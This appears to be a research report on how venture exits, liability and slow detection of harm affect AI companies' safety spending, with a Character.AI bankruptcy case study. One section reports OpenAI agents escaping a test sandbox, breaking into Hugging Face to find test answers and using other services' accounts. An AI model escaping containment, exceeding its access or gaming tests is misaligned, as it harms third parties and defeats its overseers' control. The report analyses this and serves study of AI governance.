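It is debatable whether investors should discount a liability at the rate of return they hope to earn. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) discount the chemical company DuPont's profits at 17.1 percent a year but its later legal payments at 9.8 percent, the interest rate on safe government debt in 1984. They add no risk premium to the lower rate because they assume that the size of legal payments does not rise and fall with the economy. At 9.8 percent, the $40 million loss six years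 away is worth $22.8 million today. An investor who applies 20 percent to everything may therefore undervalue future liabilities even by the usual standards of finance.

DuPont used a toxic chemical, PFOA, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. In 1984, it learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water near one of its plants. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total at 1984 value. Shapira and Zingales estimated the harm to the health of about 70,000 people nearby at $369 million or more. DuPont doubled production without building the incinerator.

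The fines and settlements that Shapira and Zingales list add up to about $1.1 billion, but DuPont paid nearly all of this between 2005 and 2017. Discounted to 1984, the payments were worth about $100 million. The incinerator therefore made financial sense only if DuPont thought its chance of being caught was greater than 19 percent.

Shapira and Zingales believe that the company's managers would have estimated a lower chance. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered a partial amnesty in 1991, chemical companies submitted 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. The case against DuPont also depended on several lucky events. For example, the victims found a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies, and a court in their state had just created a legal claim that suited their case. If four independent events each have a 50 percent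 chance, the chance that all four happen is only 6.25 percent.

That last calculation is weak because it covers only one way DuPont could have been caught, and there may have been others. Shapira and Zingales also don't know what odds the managers had in mind. But DuPont was a large, respected company that could afford to pay, and it had no venture fund waiting to exit. Even so, a long delay and doubt about whether it would be caught may have been enough to make the pollution profitable.

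The formula in the worked example assumes that every harm eventually comes to light and that the company pays for it, up to the cap. If that were true of only half of all harms, a permanent owner would lose $10 million on the tests for the likely moderate harm instead of gaining $5 million.

### Whether buyers would deduct the risk

An early exit may matter less than the example suggests. Someone who sells a house with a leaking roof usually pays for the repair indirectly, because buyers offer less. If buyers of shares likewise deducted the whole expected liability, k would be 1, and so would the part in brackets, however early the investors sold. Preventing the likely moderate harm would then earn them $5 million, the same as a permanent owner.

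This argument works well when buyers can see the danger, can tell how much a company has done about it, and expect the company to pay for any harm. For example, a company that wants to buy an AI startup might study its test records and find a fault that has already led to lawsuits. With the likely moderate harm, the exiting investors break even if buyers deduct about 78 percent of the full amount.

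Buyers cannot, however, deduct harm they do not know about from the price. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on the risks of AI emerges slowly and that pre-release tests could miss dangerous capabilities. In that case, even the seller may not know. Sometimes the seller knows and keeps quiet. The asbestos producer Johns-Manville concealed the health effects of its products for decades, according to Hou (2023), in *Limited Liability*, and by 1982 it faced more than 16,500 lawsuits. Shareholders who sold years earlier probably got a better price than fully informed buyers would have paid.

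Buyers also need to know more than that AI is dangerous in general. If they deduct $20 million from the price of every AI company, a careful company loses as much as a careless one, and neither has a reason to run more tests. Only a deduction that shrinks when a company makes its own systems safer counts towards k. Buyers can't work out from the warning about catastrophic risks in Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, how much three more months of testing would reduce those risks.

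Tests can even lower the price, since they may uncover a fault that the company must then disclose to buyers. Investors who plan to sell soon may prefer not to find out. Shapira and Zingales describe a similar reluctance at DuPont, where scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of PFOA and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

Finally, buyers deduct from the price only what they expect the company to pay, which may be much less than the harm. Johns-Manville set up a fund of more than $2 billion for its victims, but by 2019 successful claimants were receiving only 5.1 percent of what they were owed. A buyer who foresaw every illness would still have had no reason to deduct the other 94.9 percent. In the worked example, even if buyers were perfectly informed, the exiting investors would lose $21 million by preventing the rare large harm, the same as a permanent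 owner.

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes injurers who cannot pay from injurers who escape being caught, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. An investor who sells at full price before a harm comes to light has in effect escaped, even if the company can pay for the harm in full. Well-informed buyers can prevent that escape, but they don't increase the amount the company is able to pay.

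The value of 0.5 for k is a guess, and the right value depends on the kind of harm. It should be close to 1 for a lawsuit already under way and close to 0 for a dangerous ability that nobody has discovered. The value of q also depends on the kind of harm, but it is easier to estimate because the time harms take to appear can be measured.

### What a delay costs users

The $15 million that the company loses to rivals appears only in the investors' formula. That is right if customers switch to an equally good product, because the rivals gain what the company loses. But if no rival offers anything similar, a delay deprives users of benefits, such as when patients might wait three more months for a system that detects a disease earlier.

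If the whole $15 million were a loss of this kind, society's gain from the tests would fall from $30 million to $15 million for the rare large harm and from $20 million to $5 million for the likely moderate harm, so the tests would still be worthwhile in both cases. If the delay cost users more than $20 million, the tests would leave society worse off in the case of the likely moderate harm.

Hou reaches a related conclusion about liability. In Hou's model, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes takes more care, but its costs rise and it produces less, so customers, employees and others who benefit from its work lose out. Limited liability can therefore be better for society when these outside benefits are large. It becomes harder to justify as competition increases, because one company's caution then has little effect on the industry's total output.

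The same reasoning applies to a delayed AI model. A company with close rivals may lose many customers during three months of tests, while the customers lose little because they can switch to a rival. If that rival tests less, some of the harm may happen anyway, so the tests protect fewer people than the formula assumes. If all the companies had to run the tests at the same time, none would lose customers to the others, but users would have no alternative.

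## Estimating how long a harm takes to appear

The worked example assumes a 25 percent chance (q) that a harm comes to light before the investors exit. Replacing that guess with a figure for a real company requires estimating how long the harm takes to appear. A single estimate for the whole delay is hard to defend, because a victim may notice a fraud within days but the police may need years to trace it to an AI system. It helps to split the delay into four intervals and look for a record that dates the end of each.

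### Four intervals and their records

| Interval | Records that can date its end |
|---|---|
| Release to injury | Server logs, medical records, bank statements |
| Injury to notice | A security alarm, a diagnosis, a complaint |
| Notice to attribution | An investigator's report, a lawsuit, the company's own admission |
| Attribution to payment | A court judgment, a settlement, the company's accounts |

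Suppose that in January a company releases a program that imitates voices. In June, a criminal uses it to pose as a woman's grandson and persuades her to send money. She discovers the fraud in July, and the following March the police trace the voice to the company's program. The company compensates her two years after that. The detection lag covers the first three intervals, from release to tracing, and is 14 months. The wait for payment reduces what the claim costs in today's money, but it doesn't affect q, because buyers who know about a claim can already deduct it from the share price.

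The starting date can be unclear too. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, but OpenAI has replaced the model behind it several times. If a model from 2025 harms someone, counting from 2022 overstates the lag. An estimate of q should measure the lag from the release that the extra safety tests would have delayed.

The other dates are just as uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the forms that various bodies use to report AI incidents. All the forms include a timeline, but they do not formally define its dates. An "end date" could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

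### A break-in traced within twelve days

Security breaches can come to light quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of its *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the closed test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the break-in to 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intruder earlier that week but did not know whose model was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack within a week, and the public learned whose models were behind it twelve days after it began.

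This case shows that AI harm is not always slow to appear. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, and the injury occurred before any release of it. When harm occurs before a product's release, investors have little chance to exit first.

Several circumstances helped, however. Hugging Face had software that monitored for unusual activity, and it could analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It still could not identify the attacker. The public attribution came from OpenAI, whereas a criminal using the same models would have had no reason to come forward. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes it as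 unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

OpenAI did not report until 28 July that its agents had also used four accounts on other services. It promised to notify the services' owners, some of whom may not have noticed the use themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had seen agents break out of test environments as early as May. A company may therefore have a warning two months before potential investors do.

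The interval from attribution to payment has been much longer. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, but OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). A public-interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and California sued in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

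### Psychological harm to individual users

A harm that builds up over weeks of conversation has no obvious date of injury, but the date when other people notice it may be clearer. Bengio and colleagues cite the case of a man who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on 25 December 2021, intending to kill the Queen. The police arrested him at once. About 18 months later, a court heard that a chatbot had encouraged his plan.

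In a faster case, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Across the two cases, 4 to 18 months passed between the first outward sign of harm and a public link to a chatbot, but neither case shows when the conversations began to do damage. Lawsuits over young users of Character.AI provide more dates.

A public link between a chatbot and a harm also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. The user may have been ill before the conversations started, and a court may decide that the chatbot made no difference. The accusation can affect q more than the verdict does, because buyers may lower their offers as soon as they hear of a lawsuit.

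Both cases became public because of an arrest or a death. When someone gradually withdraws from friends after months with an AI companion, there is no police record, and nobody can yet give a typical lag for this kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of companion users show increased loneliness and take less part in social life, but few studies have followed chatbot users for long, and researchers have little access to real conversations. Companies' logs could date each message, but they could not show whether a change in the user was temporary or lasting.

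### Diffuse harm and catastrophes

In a wave of fraud, such as the likely, moderate harm in the worked example, each victim may find the loss on a bank statement within a month, but perhaps nobody will connect the thousands of small losses or discover which model wrote the messages. Hou describes the same difficulty with air pollution. If 800 companies in Chicago emit fine particles and a resident develops emphysema, the resident may be unable to show whether the particles caused it or which company was responsible.

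Some diffuse harms may never be noticed. Bengio and colleagues mention early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. A person whose judgement declines slightly has no reason to file a complaint, and a decline across a whole population could have many other causes. AI-assisted fraud is well documented, but even there they find little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Without such data, this report cannot give a reliable lag for diffuse harms.

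This matters for their argument that companies invest less in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They support it with a textbook on environmental policy, a review of tobacco regulation and a paper on short-term thinking in the financial crisis. These are sensible comparisons, but none measures how late AI harm appears. Their AI example, sexual images made without consent, does not show a delay either, because the victim may suffer as soon as the image spreads.

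People would probably notice a catastrophe as soon as it happened, for example if an AI system helped to shut down a country's power supply. The uncertain interval is the one between the system's release and the injury. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no cases from which to measure that interval, and we can infer little from a few years without one. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 percent a year, four years would still pass without one about two times out of three. Nor can we tell from the Hugging Face attack, which Axios calls a warning shot, when a larger harm will follow, or whether one will.

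### Asbestos and a lag of decades

Asbestos, a fireproof mineral once common in insulation and brake linings, can take decades to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, chest or abdomen. A Dutch study of 1,353 patients, *Prognosis and prognostic factors of patients with mesothelioma*, found a median of 49 years between first exposure and the disease, with a range of 19 to 78 years. A South Korean study, *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics among Malignant Mesothelioma*, found a mean of 33.7 years. Both figures are much longer than the life of a ten-year venture fund. A fund that invested when the Dutch patients were first exposed would have closed before any of them fell ill.

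The law was also slow to respond. According to *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, doctors recognised that asbestos caused lung disease as early as 1900 and had established the link to mesothelioma by 1960. American asbestos use did not peak until 1973, the same year a federal appeals court first upheld a judgment against a manufacturer. Manufacturers such as Johns-Manville had concealed the dangers, and official records were little help because death certificates had no separate category for mesothelioma until 1999.

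The first trust to compensate victims of a bankrupt asbestos company dates from 1988, 15 years after the appeals court's decision. Lederer (2005) told a US Senate committee that the Johns-Manville trust had paid claimants 10 percent of the value of their claims, but halved the share in 2001, after claims had increased. A person with a $100,000 claim who fell ill later could therefore receive $5,000 instead of $10,000. GAO reports that the median trust paid 25 percent, with rates ranging from 1.1 percent to the full amount.

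Asbestos is a poor guide to how long AI harms usually take to appear. The delay with asbestos comes mainly from how slowly the disease develops, while a fraud or break-in committed with AI can do damage within hours. AI companies can also keep detailed logs of how people use their systems. The comparison fits better when an injury builds up unnoticed, the company has a reason to keep quiet, and official records have no category for the cause.

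### What incident databases and court records leave out

Public databases of AI incidents are hard to use for estimating how long harms take to appear. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts from Stanford University's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls the figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and reporting laws apply only to very serious cases. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more attention from journalists. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreed way to compare such data over time.

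The incident databases probably make lags look too short, because an immediate, visible injury is easier to report than one that develops slowly. Reports may also miss victims who have no connection with the company. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that the harmed child is often not the account holder. If a classmate makes a fake image of a girl, the company's records may show a satisfied user and nothing about her.

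Court records have different gaps, because a confidential settlement can hide when a company accepted a claim and how much it paid. Of the 52 asbestos trusts whose procedures GAO examined, 33 had rules to protect claimants' information. Victims may well want this privacy, but it prevents researchers from calculating how long each person waited. The missing data could make estimated lags too long or too short. For example, if companies confidentially settle their clearest cases first, the public record will contain too many slow, disputed ones.

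Estimates for new products are also biased because researchers have had little time to observe them. Two years after a model's release, the data include only harms that took less than two years to appear. A researcher who stopped following the Dutch asbestos patients 30 years after their first exposure would have missed more than half of the cases and concluded that the disease always appears within 30 years. For AI, the same mistake would make q too high and early exits look less harmful than they are. Researchers should therefore record a model with no known harm after two years as "none so far" and treat its eventual lag as unknown.

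### Turning the lag into a range for q

Since the data are this weak, a range for q is more honest than a single figure. Suppose that customers use a new model for three years and that the likely moderate harm, if it happens, is equally likely to begin at any point in those years. The investors exit two years after the release. If notice and attribution together take m years, the harm comes to light before the exit only if it begins in the first 2 − m years. Therefore:

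q = (2 − m) / 3

If m is two years or more, q is zero. The value of 0.25 in the worked example corresponds to a delay of 15 months. The table uses delays from the cases above and leaves the example's other numbers unchanged.

| Notice and attribution together take | q | Investors' result from the tests, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days, as in the Hugging Face break-in | 0.66 | −0.2 |
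| 4 months, as in the teenager's case | 0.56 | −1.7 |
| 18 months, as in the Windsor Castle case | 0.17 | −7.5 |
| 2 years or more | 0 | −10 |

These delays come from individual cases that attracted wide attention, so the upper values of q are probably too optimistic for ordinary fraud. They also leave out harm that nobody ever traces, and such harm lowers the expected liability rather than q.

Even with very fast detection, the tests would cost investors slightly more than they save, because in a third of cases the harm begins after the investors have left. If they stayed for three years, q would rise to 0.99 with a 12-day lag and they would gain $4.8 million. If they left after six months, q could not exceed 0.17 however quickly victims noticed the harm. The exit date therefore deserves as much care as the lag, and it is usually easier to find out.

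The investors break even when q is two-thirds. If the whole range of q for a real company lies on one side of its break-even point, a more precise estimate of the lag would not change the decision. This is true of the rare large harm. Because of the liability cap, the investors lose $23 million on the tests if q is 0 and $21 million if q is 1, so the lag of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure, makes almost no difference to their choice.

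## Tracing who paid: the case of Character.AI

In August 2024, Google bought out the venture investors in Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play friends, therapists and romantic partners. That October, a family filed the first lawsuit over the death of a child. Two years later the company was bankrupt. Court filings, company statements and news reports show fairly well who received money and when, but not what the settlements cost or how much the company spent on safety.

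### A ledger of money and harm

Former Google employees Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. The company had no revenue when investors valued it at more than $1 billion (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

| Date | Money | Harm and response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz put in $150 million at a $1 billion valuation | |
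| February 2024 | | Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, dies by suicide |
| August 2024 | Google buys out the venture investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion | |
| October 2024 | | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI, Google and both founders |
| November 2025 | | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree in principle to settle with several families | |
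| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy | State attorneys general warn the court about safety and privacy |
| November 2026 | | 42 attorneys general object to the sale of users' data |
| December 2026 | Two bidders win an auction of the company's assets | |

The buyout came before the first lawsuit, and this order is well documented. Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024), published three days after the deal, reported that none of the investors would carry a stake over into it. Harrison Dupré dates the founders' departure to September 2024, which would still be before the lawsuit.

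Setzer died about five months before the exit, while the investors still owned their shares. The public accusation against the company came eight months after his death. The detection lag was about two years if counted from the app's launch in 2022, or less if the relevant release was a later model.

### What the investors earned

If the $1 billion valuation included the new money, the 2023 investors bought 15 percent of the company for $150 million. At a valuation of $2.5 billion, that stake was worth $375 million, 2.5 times what they had paid 17 months earlier. If the valuation excluded the new money, they owned 13 percent and collected about $326 million. Both figures are estimates, because Google did not publish what it paid each investor, and they leave out anyone who invested before 2023.

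Google paid a total of $2.7 billion, according to *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026). In return, it received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's models and hired the founders and more than two dozen researchers. Google has not disclosed how much of the money went to the founders. About 100 other employees stayed with Character.AI, which stopped training its own models from scratch and began adapting free models from other developers.

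Nobody knows what Google would have paid for the same people and technology without the risk of future lawsuits, so the high price does not prove that it deducted nothing for that risk. Google also had less reason than an ordinary buyer to examine the app's dangers. Someone who buys a whole company usually takes on its debts and legal claims, but Google did not take over the app or the company that ran it.

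### The finances in the court filing

Colin Adams, who had been chief executive for less than a month, described the company's finances in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. The news site 404 Media reported on the declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects the figures from that report. The table's monthly amounts for 2026 are eight-month totals divided by eight.

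| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 (56.1 in total) |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 (19.7 in total) |
| Highest revenue from subscriptions | 2.8 |
| Highest revenue from all sources | 5.3 |
| Loss as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) gives the same total for computing but reports that monthly revenue exceeded $5.3 million.

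The company owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It had not yet given the court a list of its assets, so the auction is the best guide to what they were worth. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that the company holds. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new firm, bid over $32 million for the app, the brand, the AI models and the adult users' accounts. That second bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

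### Whether the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy

Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted by CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Its court papers put more weight on the operational problems. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court that legal costs contributed to its failure, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

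The figures support this. Computing and pay together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Even in its best month, the company would have been $4.2 million short before legal fees. If the August loss was typical of the year, all other running costs, including legal fees, came to at most $4.8 million a month, and probably less, since revenue was not always at its peak. This limit excludes one-off settlement payments.

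The lawsuits may have cost the company more than its legal bills. Koebler points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also have very high costs but have repeatedly raised new money. Investors may have been less willing to finance a company that faced grieving families and dozens of state investigators. The limits the company placed on young users under this pressure may also have reduced its revenue.

The 2024 deal is another possible cause, because it removed the founders and much of the research team. Many of the remaining employees later quit over doubts about the company's future. Siegler reports that Disney hired the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in September 2026, and that he brought much of the technical staff with him. Weak demand for AI companions in general is a less likely explanation. PYMNTS reports that companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of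 2026, more than twelve times the figure three years earlier. In its best month, Character.AI earned about a tenth of the industry's monthly average for that quarter.

Whatever the cause, the company became much less able to pay claims. Google's deal valued it at about $2.5 billion in August 2024, and the two winning bids in 2026 total just over $52 million, about 2 percent of that. Part of the earlier value left with the founders, so the company could never have paid claimants $2.5 billion. But a victim who sued in 2026 still faced a much poorer company than one who sued in 2024, whereas the worked example treats the liability cap as fixed.

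### Who gained, lost or still has a claim

| Party | Received | Paid, lost or still claims |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investors of 2023 | Roughly $326 to $375 million for their $150 million | No known payment to any family |
| Founders | Posts at Google and an undisclosed sum | Were defendants in the first lawsuit |
| Google | The founders, their team and a licence | About $2.7 billion and an undisclosed part in the settlements |
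| Families | Settlements in several cases, on secret terms | The death or injury of a child; some private lawsuits continue |
| Users | Continued access to the app, for adults | Control over who holds their chats |
| States | No payment known | Seek limits on the sale and continue their investigations |
| Creditors | A share of the auction money | Probably a large part of what the company owes them |

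Google's gain was smaller than it may have expected, since Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI.

#### The families

Garcia alleges that her son's long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots led to his death. Other families have alleged that the chatbots pushed their children towards suicide or self-harm. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled several of these lawsuits in early 2026. A settlement ends a case without a ruling on what caused the harm, so the allegation that Character.AI caused Setzer's death remains unproven.

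Google's part in the settlements matters because Character.AI was losing millions of dollars a month. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is among the companies Trout judged able to pay a $20 billion liability, so the families who settled did not have to rely on the startup alone. But the terms are secret, so it is unknown how much each company agreed to pay or whether Character.AI had paid its part before it filed for bankruptcy. A family whose child was harmed later may also find it harder to hold Google responsible for an app it left behind in 2024.

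#### The users and the states

The attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. In a notice to the court on 14 October, they alleged that the company marketed the app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. The states want the buyer to be bound by Character.AI's privacy promises to its users.

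In November, however, the company signed a sale contract with Smirks and Pangs. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the contract required a court order that would transfer the chats without asking users again and free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. The company's assurances about privacy and age checks would lapse once the sale closed. The price then was $10 million, and the terms may have changed since.

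The company describes the deal as the sale of a working app, not of data, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) adds that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer. That leaves open what happens to the chats of someone who used the app at 15 and has since turned 18. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argues that the models may also be a problem, because the company may have built them from data it had no right to collect. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company did so. The judge will consider both sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

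#### The creditors

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under these terms, which are common in American bankruptcies, someone with an old claim can seek a share of the sale price but cannot pursue the app's new owner. Buyers will pay more for such assets, which helps creditors as a group. But the app can keep earning money for its new owner while people it may have harmed earlier compete with suppliers and other creditors for a fixed sum.

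The two bids should bring in about $44.7 million in cash. If the company kept losing $8 million a month from its bankruptcy filing until the planned closing on 31 December, it would use up about $21 million of that. Creditors would then share less than $24 million, under half of what the company owes them, and lawyers and bankers would be paid first. This estimate excludes any cash the company had when it filed. But the company may already have spent part of the $20 million, because the notice mentions an earlier prepayment agreement with Disney.

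### What the investors knew and what safety cost

There is no public figure for how much Character.AI spent on safety before or after the exit. Safety spending can't be worked out from the published figures because they separate computing from pay, and safety work uses both. It is therefore impossible to say whether the investors kept safety spending low, or whether more of it would have prevented any of the deaths.

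It is also unknown what the investors knew when they sold. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz sat on the board and was due to stay as an independent director during the transition, according to Axios. A board seat gives access to information, but no public evidence shows that the board had heard of Setzer's death by August 2024 or had discussed the risk to children. The investors may have sold simply because Google made a good offer.

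The history of the under-18 limits only partly fits the timing argument. The company ended open-ended chats for minors 15 months after the venture investors had left, so those investors did not bear the cost of losing these users. But the remaining owners and managers, who had no venture exit ahead of them on the old terms, also delayed. They let the chats continue for over a year after the first lawsuit, though they introduced milder protections in the meantime. A company that is short of cash and depends on its young users has reason to delay, whoever owns it.

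### What a held-back payment could have changed

When one company buys another, the two sides sometimes agree on a *holdback*, in which the buyer or a bank keeps part of the price for a fixed time to pay claims that come up after the sale. Whether Google's deal included one is not public. Holding back 10 percent of the 2023 investors' $375 million would have set aside $37.5 million, nearly as much as the cash from the whole 2026 auction.

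A holdback's usefulness would have depended on its length. A one-year holdback would have ended in August 2025, after Garcia had sued but before she settled, so it would have helped only if a pending lawsuit stopped the release of the money. An 18-month holdback would have lasted until February 2026, just past the settlements in principle. It would have had to last more than two years to cover people who still had claims when the company went bankrupt.

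The extra money from a holdback might have made little difference to the families who settled, because Google could pay them anyway. It would have helped later claimants more, since they can seek payment only from the bankrupt company. A holdback would also have made the investors bear some of the liability that they leave behind at an exit in the worked example.

A holdback would not necessarily have made the app safer. One agreed in August 2024 would have come too late for Setzer. It could have influenced the company before his death only if the investors had expected such a term when they invested in 2023, and deals like Google's were still new. After the exit, the investors would have had money at risk but no shares to vote in favor of stricter limits on young users.

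The contract would also have needed a rule for which claims to pay. If it paid every claim, it would attract weak ones, and investors would demand a higher price or avoid companies with young users. If it paid only after a court had found the company responsible, the families who settled in 2026 would have received nothing from it.

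## Testing whether venture funding lowers safety spending

Testing whether venture funding lowers safety spending in general requires a comparison between companies or between periods. The history of Character.AI is not enough, because nobody can know what the company would have spent under other owners.

### What a convincing comparison would need

Researchers could compare AI companies that have different owners but match in size, age and product. The match is necessary because Google, for example, differs from a chatbot startup in far more than its investors. Researchers could also follow one company before and after its owners change. That avoids comparing unlike companies, but safety spending may have been rising at other companies too at the time.

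Combining the two approaches partly solves this problem. Suppose safety's share of computing power rises from 4 to 7 percent at 20 startups that pass from venture funds to owners who plan to stay, and from 4 to 6 percent over the same years at 20 similar startups that keep their venture investors. The general trend accounts for 2 of the 3 points, which leaves 1 point for the change of owner. Even that point may not be due to the change if the new owners picked startups that already planned to spend more on safety. Comparing startups backed by funds of different ages might be cleaner, because a fund's closing date doesn't depend on a startup's safety plans. But Barrot found that ageing funds choose older companies, so researchers would have to compare startups of the same age.

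In the worked example, a permanent owner would pay for the tests against the likely moderate harm but exiting investors would not, and neither would pay for the tests against the rare large harm. If real companies behave this way, a study that counted only work on catastrophic risks might find no difference between owners and miss a real effect on protection against fraud.

None of the work on AI discussed below makes such a comparison. It consists of theoretical models, which make assumptions about how companies behave, and grades and test results, which do not isolate the influence of owners. Recent changes of ownership do not help much either. The Character.AI deal removed the founders and much of the research team along with the investors. Anthropic's listing is too recent, and it left the founders in control.

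### Safety's share of computing power and staff

A comparison also needs a measure of safety spending, and the public ones are poor. Computing power is probably the best starting point because it is a developer's largest expense. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety. The estimate covers one week and relies on staff's best efforts to label their work.

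The 6 percent is a share of research computing only. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its computing expenses in the first half of 2026 went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that 73 percent was research, safety accounted for about 4.4 percent of total computing expenses. The true figure could be higher or lower, since one week may not be typical.

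Safety's share of spending can also fall while the amount spent on safety rises. Anthropic's quarterly expense for computing and infrastructure grew from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. A company whose total spending grew that fast could halve safety's share and still spend twice as much on safety. Whether that is enough depends on how much more dangerous its models have become.

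Staff numbers are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. This breakdown has no category for safety, and Epoch cannot separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. A headcount would also depend on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably may belong to a safety team at one company and a product team at another.

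### Testing time and broken pledges

Testing time is easy to understand, but companies seldom disclose it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test its strongest models, after allowing months for earlier ones. Fewer days do not always mean less testing, because a company can automate its tests and run more of them at once. But these methods cannot speed up some work, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory.

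Outsiders can later check whether a company kept its pledges. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised amount.

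Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the computing power it set aside would have shrunk as a share of the company's total. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, set aside 20 for safety work, and then quadrupled its total every year, those 20 units would be 5 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after two. Readers can therefore infer little about later safety budgets from a pledge of a fixed amount unless the company also publishes how fast its computing power is growing.

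Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, according to the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. Some of them made pausing depend on what competitors do. Google and Meta finance their AI work from established businesses, so companies that relied on venture capital were not the only ones to back away from their pledges.

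### What the AI Safety Index can show

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, scoring 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. xAI, which grew on outside investors' money, scored 0.65, and the French startup Mistral scored 0.33.

The average grade is almost the same for venture-funded companies and those owned by large technology groups. It is 1.48 for Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, and 1.40 for Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. The other two companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, fit neither group well. But SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, before the experts graded it. If xAI counts as group-owned, the averages become 1.76 and 1.21, and the venture-funded companies look clearly better. With so few companies, reclassifying one can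 change the result.

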